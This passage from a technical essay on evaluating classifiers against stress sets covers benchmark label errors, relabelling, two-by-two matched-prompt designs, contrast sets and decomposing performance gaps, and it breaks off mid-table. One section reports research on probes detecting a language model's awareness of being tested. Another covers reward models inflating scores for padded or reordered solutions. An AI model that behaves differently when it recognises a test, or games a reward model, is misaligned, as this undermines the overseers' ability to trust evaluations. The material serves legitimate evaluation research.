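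The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required an unnecessary detail. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but the tests also covered two others.

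OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the rest of the benchmark may contain more faulty ones. Auditing failures is also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions.

The faults did not affect all models equally, since a faulty answer key can favour a model that was trained on it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible, and took this as a sign that the model had been trained on information about the fixes. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning linked it to a particular software release.

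Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath shows how much test makers can underestimate their own errors. Epoch AI first estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) assumed 10% to be cautious. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and the paper estimated that unlimited further attempts would raise this to 70% at most. Subtracting the 10% assumed faulty from the remaining 30% left 20% that were probably too hard for the models of the time.

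According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If the error rate was 42% rather than 10%, faulty problems could account for all of the 30% that the earlier models seemed unable to solve. Some faulty problems may have been solvable, though, so some of the 30% may still have been too hard.

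Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed similar. This is roughly what we would expect if the label errors were independent of which model was answering. For open-ended answers, the loss in score from wrong keys is simpler to calculate than in the two-label formula, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong key.

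### Relabelling and scoring disputed items

The most direct remedy is to relabel both the ordinary test set and the stress set. New annotators should see the items mixed together, without the old labels, the predictor's answers or any sign of which set an item came from. They should follow one written rule, which should be the rule used for the training items if the aim is to find out whether the predictor learned its task. If a company wants to use the predictor under another rule, a second round of labelling under that rule will show how much accuracy is lost.

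Checking only the apparent errors would bias the result. In the example with 15% wrong labels, a stress set of 1,000 items has 220 apparent errors, and in 135 of them the predictor is right and the label is wrong. Correcting those labels raises measured accuracy from 78% to 91.5%. This is above the true 90% because the predictor and the label are both wrong on another 15 items, which still count as correct.

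Checking a small random sample of labels won't give a precise correction for labeling errors. True accuracy is a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e), where m is measured accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. If annotators check 100 stress items and find 15 wrong labels, the 95% interval for e runs from about 8% to 22%. With a measured accuracy of 78%, true accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 100%. Most stress sets are small enough to relabel completely, which removes this sampling error.

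If several people relabel the cases, we can also report results by how much the annotators agree. The table below gives invented figures for the classifier's indirect requests, using five new annotators and the original reference labels.

| Annotators in agreement | Ordinary test: items | Error rate | Stress set: items | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 of 5 | 160 | 20% | 120 | 25% |
| 3 of 5 | 40 | 45% | 180 | 48% |
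| All indirect requests | 200 | 25% | 300 | 39% |

The 14-point gap falls to 5 points among requests with high agreement and about 3 among disputed ones, so most of the gap comes from the larger share of disputed requests in the stress set. Dropping these requests would remove a source of label error but also make the test easier.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski propose scoring a model against the whole distribution of human answers when people really disagree about an item. One measure is cross-entropy, −Σ p_k log q_k, where p_k is the share of people who chose label k and q_k is the probability the predictor gives it. Suppose 60% of annotators call a request high-stakes. A predictor that gives "high-stakes" a probability of 0.6 and one that gives it 0.99 both match the majority label, but their cross-entropies are 0.67 and 1.85 (lower is better).

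Even a perfect predictor has a cross-entropy of 0.67 on that request, compared with 0 on a request where everyone agrees. Raw cross-entropy will therefore be higher on a stress set with more disagreement, however good the predictor is. Subtracting each item's lowest achievable cross-entropy removes this effect.

The method needs many annotators. When opinion is nearly evenly split, the estimated share choosing a label has a standard error of about 22 percentage points with five annotators and about 5 with 100. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which has 100 annotations per item. Its SNLI and MNLI parts consist of pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had chosen the majority label. Researchers still use these parts to study ambiguous labels, for example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026).

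### Fixing the answers first, and checks by language models

Settling the labels before running any model prevents the temptation to reinterpret them, in either direction, after seeing which items a predictor fails. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) did this for ProdCases, a set of 24 hand-written scenarios for software agents. In one scenario, a monitor shows a process overwriting files on a server, with more than 4,000 changed in 90 seconds. The correct action is to stop the process immediately, and the wrong one is to wait for a colleague to review it.

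Choi and Kwon required each correct answer to follow from observed events, so that it would not depend on whether the agent should trust someone's report. Before they looked at any model's behaviour, they had the language model Gemini-3.1-Pro check the 24 answers, and it agreed with all of them.

That agreement makes careless slips less likely, but it doesn't prove the answers are correct. Language models may share mistakes with one another and with an author who used one for drafting. Epoch AI found considerable overlap in the FrontierMath problems that different models solved, and concluded that even models from different developers have similar skills. A model's answer also can't show how people would divide over a disputed item or which labelling rule a company should use. Checks by models may be weakest for underspecified prompts. In EdgeBench-Pilot, for example, the model judge agreed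 least with the researchers on prompts with missing information.

The checking model should not also be a model under test. If an author drops every item on which the checker disagrees with the key, the checker will score 100% on what remains, provided it answers the same way again. ProdCases has a mild form of this problem. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 reviewed the items against two of the design rules, including the one about observed events, and Choi and Kwon later tested it and five other models on those items.

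People can find faults that earlier checks missed. For another part of the same paper, a language model altered 351 scenarios so that a different answer became correct. After the scenarios passed automated format checks and spot checks by an author, two annotators independently reviewed 88 of them. They disagreed on four, which a third person settled. The review found that five of the 88 had an invalid answer.

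Models are still useful for finding labels that may be wrong. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but waited for a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores.

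## Comparing matched prompts that differ in one respect

A stress set usually differs from the training items in both what its prompts contain and how they are written, so its error rate alone can't show which difference causes the errors. To separate the two, the tester writes control prompts that share the stress set's form (its length, layout and tone) but lack the property that should make the stress prompts hard. If the predictor also does badly on the controls, the unfamiliar form causes some of its errors.

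### The two-by-two design

The full experiment tests every combination of content (ordinary or edge-case) and form (ordinary or the unfamiliar form of the stress set). For the invented high-stakes classifier, the edge-case content could be a danger the user mentions only in passing, and the unfamiliar form could be a terse work order for a software agent. The table gives one high-stakes example of each combination, with invented error rates.

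| | Ordinary form (chat message) | Stress-set form (work order) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content (danger stated) | "My father has chest pain and his arm is numb, what should I do?" Error 8% | "Task: answer customer. Message: father has chest pain, numb arm." Error 20% |
| Edge content (danger in passing) | "My father's off his food and keeps rubbing his left arm. Any ideas for a light supper?" Error 25% | "Task: suggest light supper. Notes: diner off food, keeps rubbing left arm." Error 45% |

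Each cell also needs the same proportion of low-stakes prompts. Otherwise, a classifier that flags every work order would score well in the right-hand column. Annotators should label all four cells by the same rule, because shortening a request can remove the detail that made it high-stakes.

Changing only the form adds 12 percentage points to the 8% baseline error rate, and changing only the content adds 17. If the effects were additive, changing both would give an error rate of 37%. The actual rate is 45%, so the combination adds another 8 points. This extra amount is the interaction, p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where p11 is the error rate with both changes, p10 and p01 are the rates with one change each, and p00 is the rate with neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the same formula for trials that test two treatments at once.

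The control prompts show that work orders with an obvious danger already have an error rate of 20%. A tester who had only the 8% and 45% cells might attribute the whole 37-point gap to the hidden danger.

The extra 8 points could arise without any special weakness for hidden dangers in work orders, because a change that makes errors more likely adds fewer points to an error rate near zero, such as 8%, than to one of 25%. Statisticians often allow for this by using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale the four error rates are −2.44 with neither change, −1.39 with the new form, −1.10 with the edge content and −0.20 with both. Form alone adds 1.06 and content alone adds 1.34, which predicts −0.04 for the combination, an error rate of about 49%. The actual rate of 45% is slightly lower, so the interaction on this scale is −0.16.

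*Annual Research Review*, on developmental disorders, notes that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Finding an interaction on one scale is therefore unremarkable. A reversal is more informative because if work orders raised the error rate for plain dangers and lowered it for hidden ones, they would do so on every scale.

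*When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* advises choosing a suitable scale and testing for interactions on it. Percentage points suit a company that wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect, while log-odds may suit a question about how the classifier works. Readers can calculate the interaction on either scale if the tester publishes all four error rates.

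Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating the separate effects. With 250 independent prompts per cell, the 95% interval is about 6 to 18 points for the 12-point form effect and about −2 to 18 points for the 8-point interaction. Even with 1,000 per cell, we couldn't distinguish the log-odds interaction of −0.16 from zero. Writing every request in both forms usually narrows the interval for the form effect, because we then compare two versions of the same request.

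### A probe that recognised the layout of a test

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a two-by-two design to examine probes for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so a probe could succeed by recognising the layout.

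Devbunova had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite real user requests in benchmark layout, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as conversational test items. One probe had the usual training, on benchmark questions and unedited user requests. Another had paired training, which also included the rewritten requests and the conversational test items. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

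| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests, unedited | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, putting user requests in benchmark layout raised the share from 0% to 94.5%. Among prompts in this layout, real benchmark questions scored only 4.3 points higher than rewritten requests. Giving the requests an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

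Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for user requests, so Devbunova selected requests to match the benchmark's distribution of lengths. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes included answers in the rewritten questions. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, so the unintended answers had hidden part of the effect of layout.

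The good results of paired training are harder to interpret. The conversational test items all came from one collection of dialogues, and only the rewritten requests had passed through DeepSeek-V3. The probe was trained and tested on prompts from the same sources, so it could have learned to recognise those sources instead of the difference between testing and real use. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the data sets are only stand-ins for the intended condition.

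Using a single wording for each condition is also risky. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studied probes built from a contrast between two prompts. The choice of prompts determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested, and the results ranged widely enough to include those of two published studies that had reached opposite conclusions. The paper recommends using many prompts, crossing both sides of the contrast, and applying the same scoring to a control direction with no relevant content.

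### Edits that keep the label and edits that flip it

Testers can also make matched prompts by editing existing ones. A label-preserving edit changes something that shouldn't affect the correct label, and tests whether the predictor's output stays the same. Researchers have tested deception probes this way by changing only the style of a text. A label-flipping edit changes the detail that determines the label, and tests whether the output changes with it. For example, changing "What's the maximum dose of paracetamol for a four-year-old?" to "What year did paracetamol go on sale?" changes the label from high-stakes to not high-stakes.

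A predictor that uses only the topic and flags everything medical will look perfectly stable under edits that preserve both the topic and the label, because its answers won't change. It may also do well on an ordinary test set in which most medical requests are high-stakes. But if two prompts share a topic and have opposite labels, it gives both the same answer and gets exactly one right, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%. Its AUROC on them is 0.5 because the high-stakes and low-stakes prompts have the same topics and therefore the same scores.

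*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of comparison a general method. A contrast set is a group of close variants of one test item that usually have a different label from the original. Researchers who knew the data well edited items from ten data sets by hand, and did not choose edits to fool a particular model. They measured consistency, the share of contrast sets on which a model gets the original and every variant right.

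Models of the time scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the original tests. These separate scores don't show how often a model gets both items in a pair right, which is called consistency. One test used sentences like "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where the last word determines whether "with" belongs to the verb or the noun. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones, but got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it would have got both right in about 30% (0.647 × 0.460). Its consistency was lower because it mostly gave the same analysis whatever the last words were.

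The edits might have made the items harder. To check, Gardner and colleagues took the tests for four of the data sets themselves, and nobody answered items they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on film reviews, 1.2 on arguments for and against a claim, and 3.0 and 6.8 on two reading tests. The model's score on the second reading test fell by 15.1 points, so greater difficulty may explain part of that drop but probably not all of it. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets can reveal a model's faults but can't show that it has none, because nobody can write every possible variant.

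In an earlier test, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*) used templates to make matched items in bulk. They suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI's premise–hypothesis pairs assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. This shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge" with the same hypothesis. Their test set, HANS, covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. For each of the three, they wrote five templates on which the shortcut works and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template.

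All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested, including BERT, were nearly always right where the shortcuts worked, but where the shortcuts failed, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Unfamiliar form probably doesn't explain the failures, because both halves of the test consist of similar short sentences. The test also uses only verbs that had appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each relevant construction.

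People also did worse on HANS. Crowd workers scored 76% on it, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study. But they did about equally well when the premise implied the hypothesis (75%) and when it did not (77%). General difficulty would not explain why the models' errors were almost all of one kind. Most of the models also did very well on HANS after training on similar examples, so they were able to learn the task.

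### When an edit changes more than it should

Matched comparisons are simplest when a fixed rule makes the change. In *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) applied one transformation at a time, such as blurring or a colour change, to every medical image in a test set. Any change in performance must then come from that transformation. If the images came from another hospital instead, we could not tell what caused a drop in performance.

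Rewriting a prompt rarely follows such a fixed rule. Someone who makes a request less direct may also make it longer or more polite.

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports an example of this in generated images. The researchers tested a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on pictures of plates in grass. When the image generator Stable Diffusion made the pictures from a plain description, the classifier recognised only 2% of the plates. But ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, and almost all the generated plates were empty, even when the description didn't mention grass.

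Vendrow and colleagues then used ImageNet's pictures to teach the generator a new "word" for each kind of object, so that its plates would look more like those in the training data. The classifier recognised 90% of these plates without grass and 75% with it. When they asked for empty plates, the classifier recognised 6%. They confirmed the cause with another two-by-two design, photographing real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass.

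Similarly, if a language model writes the edge versions, it should also rewrite the ordinary prompts as a control, without adding the edge property. Comparing the two rewritten sets then removes any side effects of rewriting that they share.

### Label-preserving edits to reward models

Process reward models score each step of a written solution instead of only the final answer. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes in form could alter these scores. A language model wrote 5,000 solutions to 1,000 maths problems and inserted an error into half of the solutions. After exclusions, 4,687 remained. The edits added redundant steps, reordered steps that didn't depend on one another, or added expressions of confidence. None of these edits should make a solution more or less correct.

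Shihab and colleagues measured how many scores rose by more than 10%, which they call inflation, and how far the correlation between score and correctness fell. One measure can change without the other. For example, an edit that raised every score by the same amount would inflate the scores, but correct solutions would still rank above incorrect ones.

| Reward model | Original correlation | Fall in correlation: added steps | Fall in correlation: reordering | Scores inflated: added steps | Scores inflated: reordering |
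|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Math-Shepherd and Skywork were most sensitive to the order of the steps, while Qwen and DeepSeek were most sensitive to their number. RLHFlow's scores had little correlation with correctness to begin with, which may explain why it looks robust. Expressions of confidence had less effect, lowering the correlation between scores and correctness by at most 0.02 in any of the five models.

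When a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding redundant steps raises it if they score above the original average and lowers it if they score below. If a solution has k steps averaging r, and an edit adds m steps averaging s, the overall average changes by (s − r) × m/(k + m). For example, adding two redundant steps averaging 0.9 to four steps averaging 0.6 raises the score to 0.7, an increase of 17%.

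Shihab and colleagues also inserted neutral filler to test whether added text of any kind would disrupt the models. The filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, about a tenth of the effect of the redundant steps.

Shihab and colleagues also checked whether the edits preserved the labels. Three annotators examined 500 edited solutions and judged invalid 3.6% of those with added steps, 11.3% of those with reordered steps and 1.1% of those with confident wording. The solutions flagged as invalid were removed, but most of the edited solutions had no human check, so some faulty reorderings probably remain. A reward model should give a lower score to a solution whose steps no longer follow from one another, so part of the measured effect of reordering may come from the model correctly penalizing faulty solutions.

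Such comparisons also need enough pairs. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that compares a reward model's scores for answers differing in properties such as length, confidence or formatting. The library reports the result as Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by a measure of spread. Its built-in test has only one to three pairs for each property. On two pairs, the Skywork reward model appeared to penalise confident answers heavily (d = −2.08), while the ArmoRM reward model appeared to favour them about as heavily (d = 2.40).

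Even if confidence had no effect, two pairs would point in the same direction half the time. The size of d is just as unreliable. When calculated from the differences within pairs, d is 7.8 for differences of 0.5 and 0.6 but 0.9 for differences of 0.1 and 1.0, which have the same average. The library's test for repetition has only one pair, so there is no spread and d comes out infinite. Nadaf warns that these figures are unstable and recommends using 10 to 30 times as many pairs and calculating intervals by repeatedly resampling the pairs.

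### Where matching breaks down

Editing a prompt may produce text that nobody would write. For example, one HANS template produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran", which is grammatical but odd. Errors on such a prompt may come from its unfamiliar form and have little to do with the property under test. Testing an equally odd edit without that property, like the neutral filler for reward models, gives some idea of how much the oddness affects the results.

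Not every prompt can take every form, so Devbunova first selected the user requests that would make sense as a multiple-choice question or a structured problem. The results apply to those requests, and the ones left out may behave differently.

Some properties that make a prompt an edge case can't be separated from its form. "What's the schedule?" is ambiguous because it is so short. Adding the missing context would make it as long as an ordinary prompt but remove the ambiguity. Padding it with irrelevant text would keep the ambiguity but make its form unusual in another way. Similarly, conflicting instructions require at least two instructions, and burying a warning in a long document requires a long prompt.

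In these cases one cell of the two-by-two table is empty, and the tester can measure only the joint effect of form and content. Reweighting the existing data can't separate the two, because it can balance only properties that already vary separately. The tester can still make a partial comparison if some ambiguous requests are as long as some clear ones, but the result provides little evidence about the very short requests that raised the problem.

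## Splitting the performance gap into its causes

Writing matched prompts takes time, and some edge cases have no matched form. A tester who already has an ordinary test set and a stress set can instead calculate how much of the performance gap comes from a different mix of inputs and how much from different labels. The calculation relies on inputs that occur in both sets, so the tester first has to check how much the sets overlap.

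### Estimating the overlap

The usual tool is a second classifier, called a domain classifier, that predicts from an item's text which set it came from. To train it, the tester pools the two sets and marks each item with its source. This step doesn't use the high-stakes labels.

Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of an input x under the training distribution P and the stress distribution Q, and let α be the share of the pool that comes from the stress set. An ideal domain classifier would output the probability that x came from the stress set,

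π(x) = αq(x) / [αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)].

Rearranging this gives the density ratio, which measures how much more common an input is in the stress set than in the ordinary data:

q(x)/p(x) = π(x)/(1 − π(x)) × (1 − α)/α.

In the invented high-stakes example, the ordinary and stress sets each have 1,000 items, so α is 0.5 and the last factor is 1. Of the 1,000 plainly worded requests in the pool, 200 come from the stress set, so π is 0.2 and the density ratio is 0.25. Of the 500 indirect requests, 300 come from the stress set, so π is 0.6 and the ratio is 1.5. Instructions to software agents occur only in the stress set, so π is 1 and the ratio is infinite. With 8,000 ordinary items in the same proportions, π for a plain request would fall to 0.03, but the last factor would rise to 8 and the ratio would still be 0.25.

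A real domain classifier only approximates π. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) warns that density ratios obtained this way can be severely biased when the two samples differ in size or overlap poorly. Cai and colleagues recommend checking that the domain classifier is calibrated. For example, about 60% of the items to which it gives a probability of 60% should come from the stress set. Its average probability should also be close to α. They apply the classifier only to items outside its training set, because a flexible classifier can memorise where its training items came from.

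### Importance weighting

If the labels follow the same rule in both sets, the density ratio lets us predict the error on the stress set from the ordinary test set. We multiply each ordinary item's loss by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so that kinds of input that are more common in the stress set count for more. This is importance weighting. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, set out the identity behind it:

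E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)].

The identity also requires every input that occurs under Q to occur under P. Developers mostly use the weights to retrain a model for a new population, but they can also use them to estimate a fixed model's error.

In the invented example, the 800 plain requests get a weight of 0.25 and the 200 indirect ones a weight of 1.5. The weighted average error is

(800 × 0.25 × 4% + 200 × 1.5 × 25%) / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 1.5) = 16.6%.

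The predicted error of 16.6% applies to the half of the stress set that consists of plain and indirect requests. The classifier's actual error on that half is 25% (125 out of 500). A different mix of familiar requests therefore explains the rise from 8.2% to 16.6%, and something else must explain the rise from 16.6% to 25%. The method gives no prediction for the agent instructions, because there are no ordinary items of that kind to reweight.

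Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise, since a few heavily weighted items can dominate it. The effective sample size measures this loss. Maia Polo and Vicente express it as a share of the n items:

ESS = (Σw_i)² / (n Σw_i²).

Equal weights give an ESS of 100%. If all the weight falls on a single item, the sample is only as informative as that item, as *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) notes. In the invented example, the weights and their squares each sum to 500, so the ESS is 500²/(1,000 × 500), or 50%. The weighted estimate is roughly as precise as one from 500 unweighted items.

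An acceptable ESS does not mean that the training distribution covers the stress set. If agent instructions made up 99% of the stress set instead of half, and plain and indirect requests stayed in the same proportion to each other, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the ESS would still be 50%. The average weight is a better warning because it should be 1 when P covers Q. With agent instructions at half the stress set, it is 0.5, because that half has no counterpart in the training distribution. Software that rescales the weights to sum to 1 hides this difference.

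Some practitioners flatten large weights by raising each one to a power λ between 0 and 1, which *Locally Optimized Random Forests* describes as a common technique. With λ = 0.5, the ESS in the example rises to 83%, but the estimated error falls from 16.6% to 12.0%, closer to the ordinary 8.2%. The flattened weights make the estimate steadier, but they correct for only part of the shift.

Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that describing the inputs with more features can never raise the ESS of an unlimited sample. If each of ten unrelated features alone would leave an ESS of 80%, using all ten leaves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. They recommend selecting features before weighting, which is sensible when retraining a model. In a diagnosis, however, dropping a feature also leaves out any difference between the sets that involves it, and the effect of that difference is then attributed to another cause.

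### Sets that are too easy to tell apart

A domain classifier can often separate a designed stress set perfectly from ordinary data using a trivial feature. If every stress prompt starts with "Task:" and no ordinary request does, that one word is enough to score 100%. The high-stakes classifier may ignore the word, so the score doesn't show that the difference between the sets causes errors. Error can also rise when the prompts are identical. If someone copied the ordinary test set and reversed all its labels, the domain classifier could only guess, but the high-stakes classifier's error would rise from 8.2% to 91.8%.

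Perfect separation also ruins the density ratio estimate. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred on m and −m. The curves overlap everywhere, and the logarithm of their density ratio at x is 2mx. With m = 4 and 1,000 draws from each curve, there is a 94% chance that every draw falls on its own side of zero. A domain classifier fitted to such samples can keep becoming more confident without misclassifying any of them, so its estimated ratios approach zero on one side and infinity on the other, even though the true ratio at x = 0.5 is only about 55. The sample size needed to rule out this problem grows exponentially with m².

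Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, estimates became unreliable once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions, the average logarithm of their density ratio, exceeded about 20. In one test, the fitted ratio was far off even with 10,000 samples and a one-parameter classifier that could represent the true ratio exactly. They got better results by building a chain of intermediate data sets between the two originals, estimating the ratio between each neighbouring pair and multiplying the results. This method can work when the distributions overlap only slightly, but it still assumes that one distribution covers the other, so it can't supply the missing ratio for agent instructions.

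The simplest check for overlap is to plot a histogram of the logarithms of the estimated ratios for both sets. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends this because the logarithms become extremely positive or negative where the distributions overlap little. If a trivial marker such as "Task:" causes the separation, the tester can remove it from the domain classifier's input and repeat the check. This assumes that the marker doesn't affect the predictor, which the tester can check by adding "Task:" to ordinary requests.

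### A decomposition in three steps

Importance weighting assumes that the labels follow the same rule in both sets, which is one of the things a tester wants to find out. Cai and colleagues drop this assumption in their method, DISDE (short for distribution shift decomposition). They compare P and Q by way of a third distribution S, which contains only inputs that the two share:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

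An input is common under S if it is common under both P and Q, and it has zero frequency under S if it is missing from either set.

Let r_P(x) be the predictor's average loss on input x when the label comes from the training distribution, and r_Q(x) its average loss when the label comes from the stress distribution. We start with the ordinary error, E_P[r_P]. We then change the inputs from P to S but keep the training labels, which gives E_S[r_P]. Next we keep the inputs and switch to the stress set's labels, which gives E_S[r_Q]. Finally we change the inputs from S to Q and arrive at the stress-set error, E_Q[r_Q]. The changes along the way must add up to the performance gap:

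R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q]).

Going through S means we never need to know how the training distribution would label an input it doesn't contain. We call the three parts the mix term, the labelling term and the unfamiliar-input term. The mix term is large when the inputs the sets share are harder than the average ordinary input. The labelling term is large when the predictor does worse on the same kinds of input under the stress set's labels. The unfamiliar-input term is large when the predictor does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the ordinary data.

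For the invented classifier, the kind of request serves as the input x.

| Kind of request | p | q | pq/(p + q) | Share of S | Error, training labels | Error, stress labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 4/7 | 4% | 4% |
| Indirectly worded | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 3/7 | 25% | 39% |
| Absent from training | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – | 50% |

Under the training labels, the average error on S is (4/7) × 4% + (3/7) × 25%, or 13%. Under the stress labels it is (4/7) × 4% + (3/7) × 39%, or 19%. The gap then splits as follows:

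- The mix term is 13 − 8.2 = 4.8 points.
- The labelling term is 19 − 13 = 6.0 points.
- The unfamiliar-input term is 37.5 − 19 = 18.5 points.

They add up to the full gap of 29.3 points.

Real text doesn't come sorted into kinds that can be counted, and nobody can draw samples from S, so Cai and colleagues reweight the two existing sets with the domain classifier. When the sets are equally large, each ordinary item gets the weight π(x) and each stress item the weight 1 − π(x), so items that look as if they could have come from the other set count most. In the invented example, the ordinary plain and indirect requests get weights of 0.2 and 0.6. Their weighted error is (800 × 0.2 × 4% + 200 × 0.6 × 25%)/280, again 13%. These weights can't exceed 1, whereas an importance weight has no upper limit.

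The ordinary items in this calculation should come from the ordinary test set. The predictor's error is usually lower on items it was trained on, so using those items would add the effect of overfitting to the gap.

Sampling error matters more for the separate terms than for the gap as a whole. If we treat the composition of S as known, the labelling term of 6.0 points has a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points. Cai and colleagues recommend estimating such intervals by resampling the data and repeating the calculation.

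DISDE also requires a loss that is computed for each item and then averaged. This rules out F1 and AUROC, which depends on comparisons between pairs of items. Decomposing a probe's results therefore requires either the error rate at a chosen score threshold or another per-item loss.

Cai and colleagues warn that the decomposition is invalid if P and Q share no inputs. Software may still output values for all three terms, because a fitted domain classifier rarely outputs exactly 0 or 1. Suppose that, out of 1,000 stress prompts, the classifier gives 997 a 99.9% probability of being stress prompts and the other three a 90% probability. Those three then carry 23% of the total weight, so the labelling term depends heavily on whether the predictor gets them right.

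### What the unfamiliar-input term leaves open

The largest part of the gap in the example, 18.5 points, is also the hardest to interpret. Six of those points come from the mix of requests, not from new prompts. Indirect requests make up 60% of the familiar half of the stress set but only 43% of S, so the classifier's error is 25% on that half, 6 points higher than on S. The agent instructions then raise the error to 37.5%, which accounts for the other 12.5 points.

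These 12.5 points have no training counterpart, so the decomposition can't show whether the classifier should have got these prompts right. The training items may have contained many examples of serious consequences that the user never spelled out, in which case a better learner would have applied the same idea to a software agent. Or nothing in them may have indicated whether instructions to an agent count as high-stakes. In both cases the classifier gets half of these prompts wrong and the decomposition is the same. The decomposition also can't separate wrong labels from wrong answers here, because r_P does not exist for these prompts. Chen and Xia's method of pairing each prompt with a nearby training input would produce a figure, but the figure would depend on whether a chat message is a suitable neighbour for an instruction to an agent.

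*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model Validation* (2026) tests whether changes in the composition of borrowers and in their characteristics can explain a drop in a lending model's performance, and attributes any remaining gap to "intrinsic model degradation". This is a reasonable working rule for a lender whose new borrowers mostly resemble the old ones. For a stress set built to contain unfamiliar prompts, the remaining gap includes the effects of everything that the earlier steps had no data to test, so it is not necessarily due to a flaw in the predictor. Continuing the predictor's training on a few of these prompts provides separate evidence about what causes the remaining gap.

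### How the choice of features changes the answer

DISDE can replace the full input with any description Z of an item, such as a few chosen variables, a neural network's internal features, or metadata that the predictor never sees. The labelling term then covers all differences between the sets among items with the same Z, including differences in the text itself.

In the invented example, Z is the kind of request, so the "labelling" term of 6.0 points doesn't prove that anyone changed the labelling rule. The author may have discarded indirect drafts that the classifier got right, or the stress set's indirect requests may be vaguer. Five new annotators disagreed about more of the indirect requests in the stress set than in the ordinary set. When Z also includes whether the annotators agreed on each request, the labelling term falls to 1.7 points.

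The definition of S also matters. Cai and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One makes s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The other keeps only inputs for which the smaller frequency is at least some fraction ε of the larger, and makes s(x) proportional to p(x) + q(x) on those inputs. The table shows the effect of these choices on the same 2,000 results.

| Description of the items | Definition of S | Mix term | Labelling term | Unfamiliar-input term |
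|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of request | pq/(p + q) | 4.8 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
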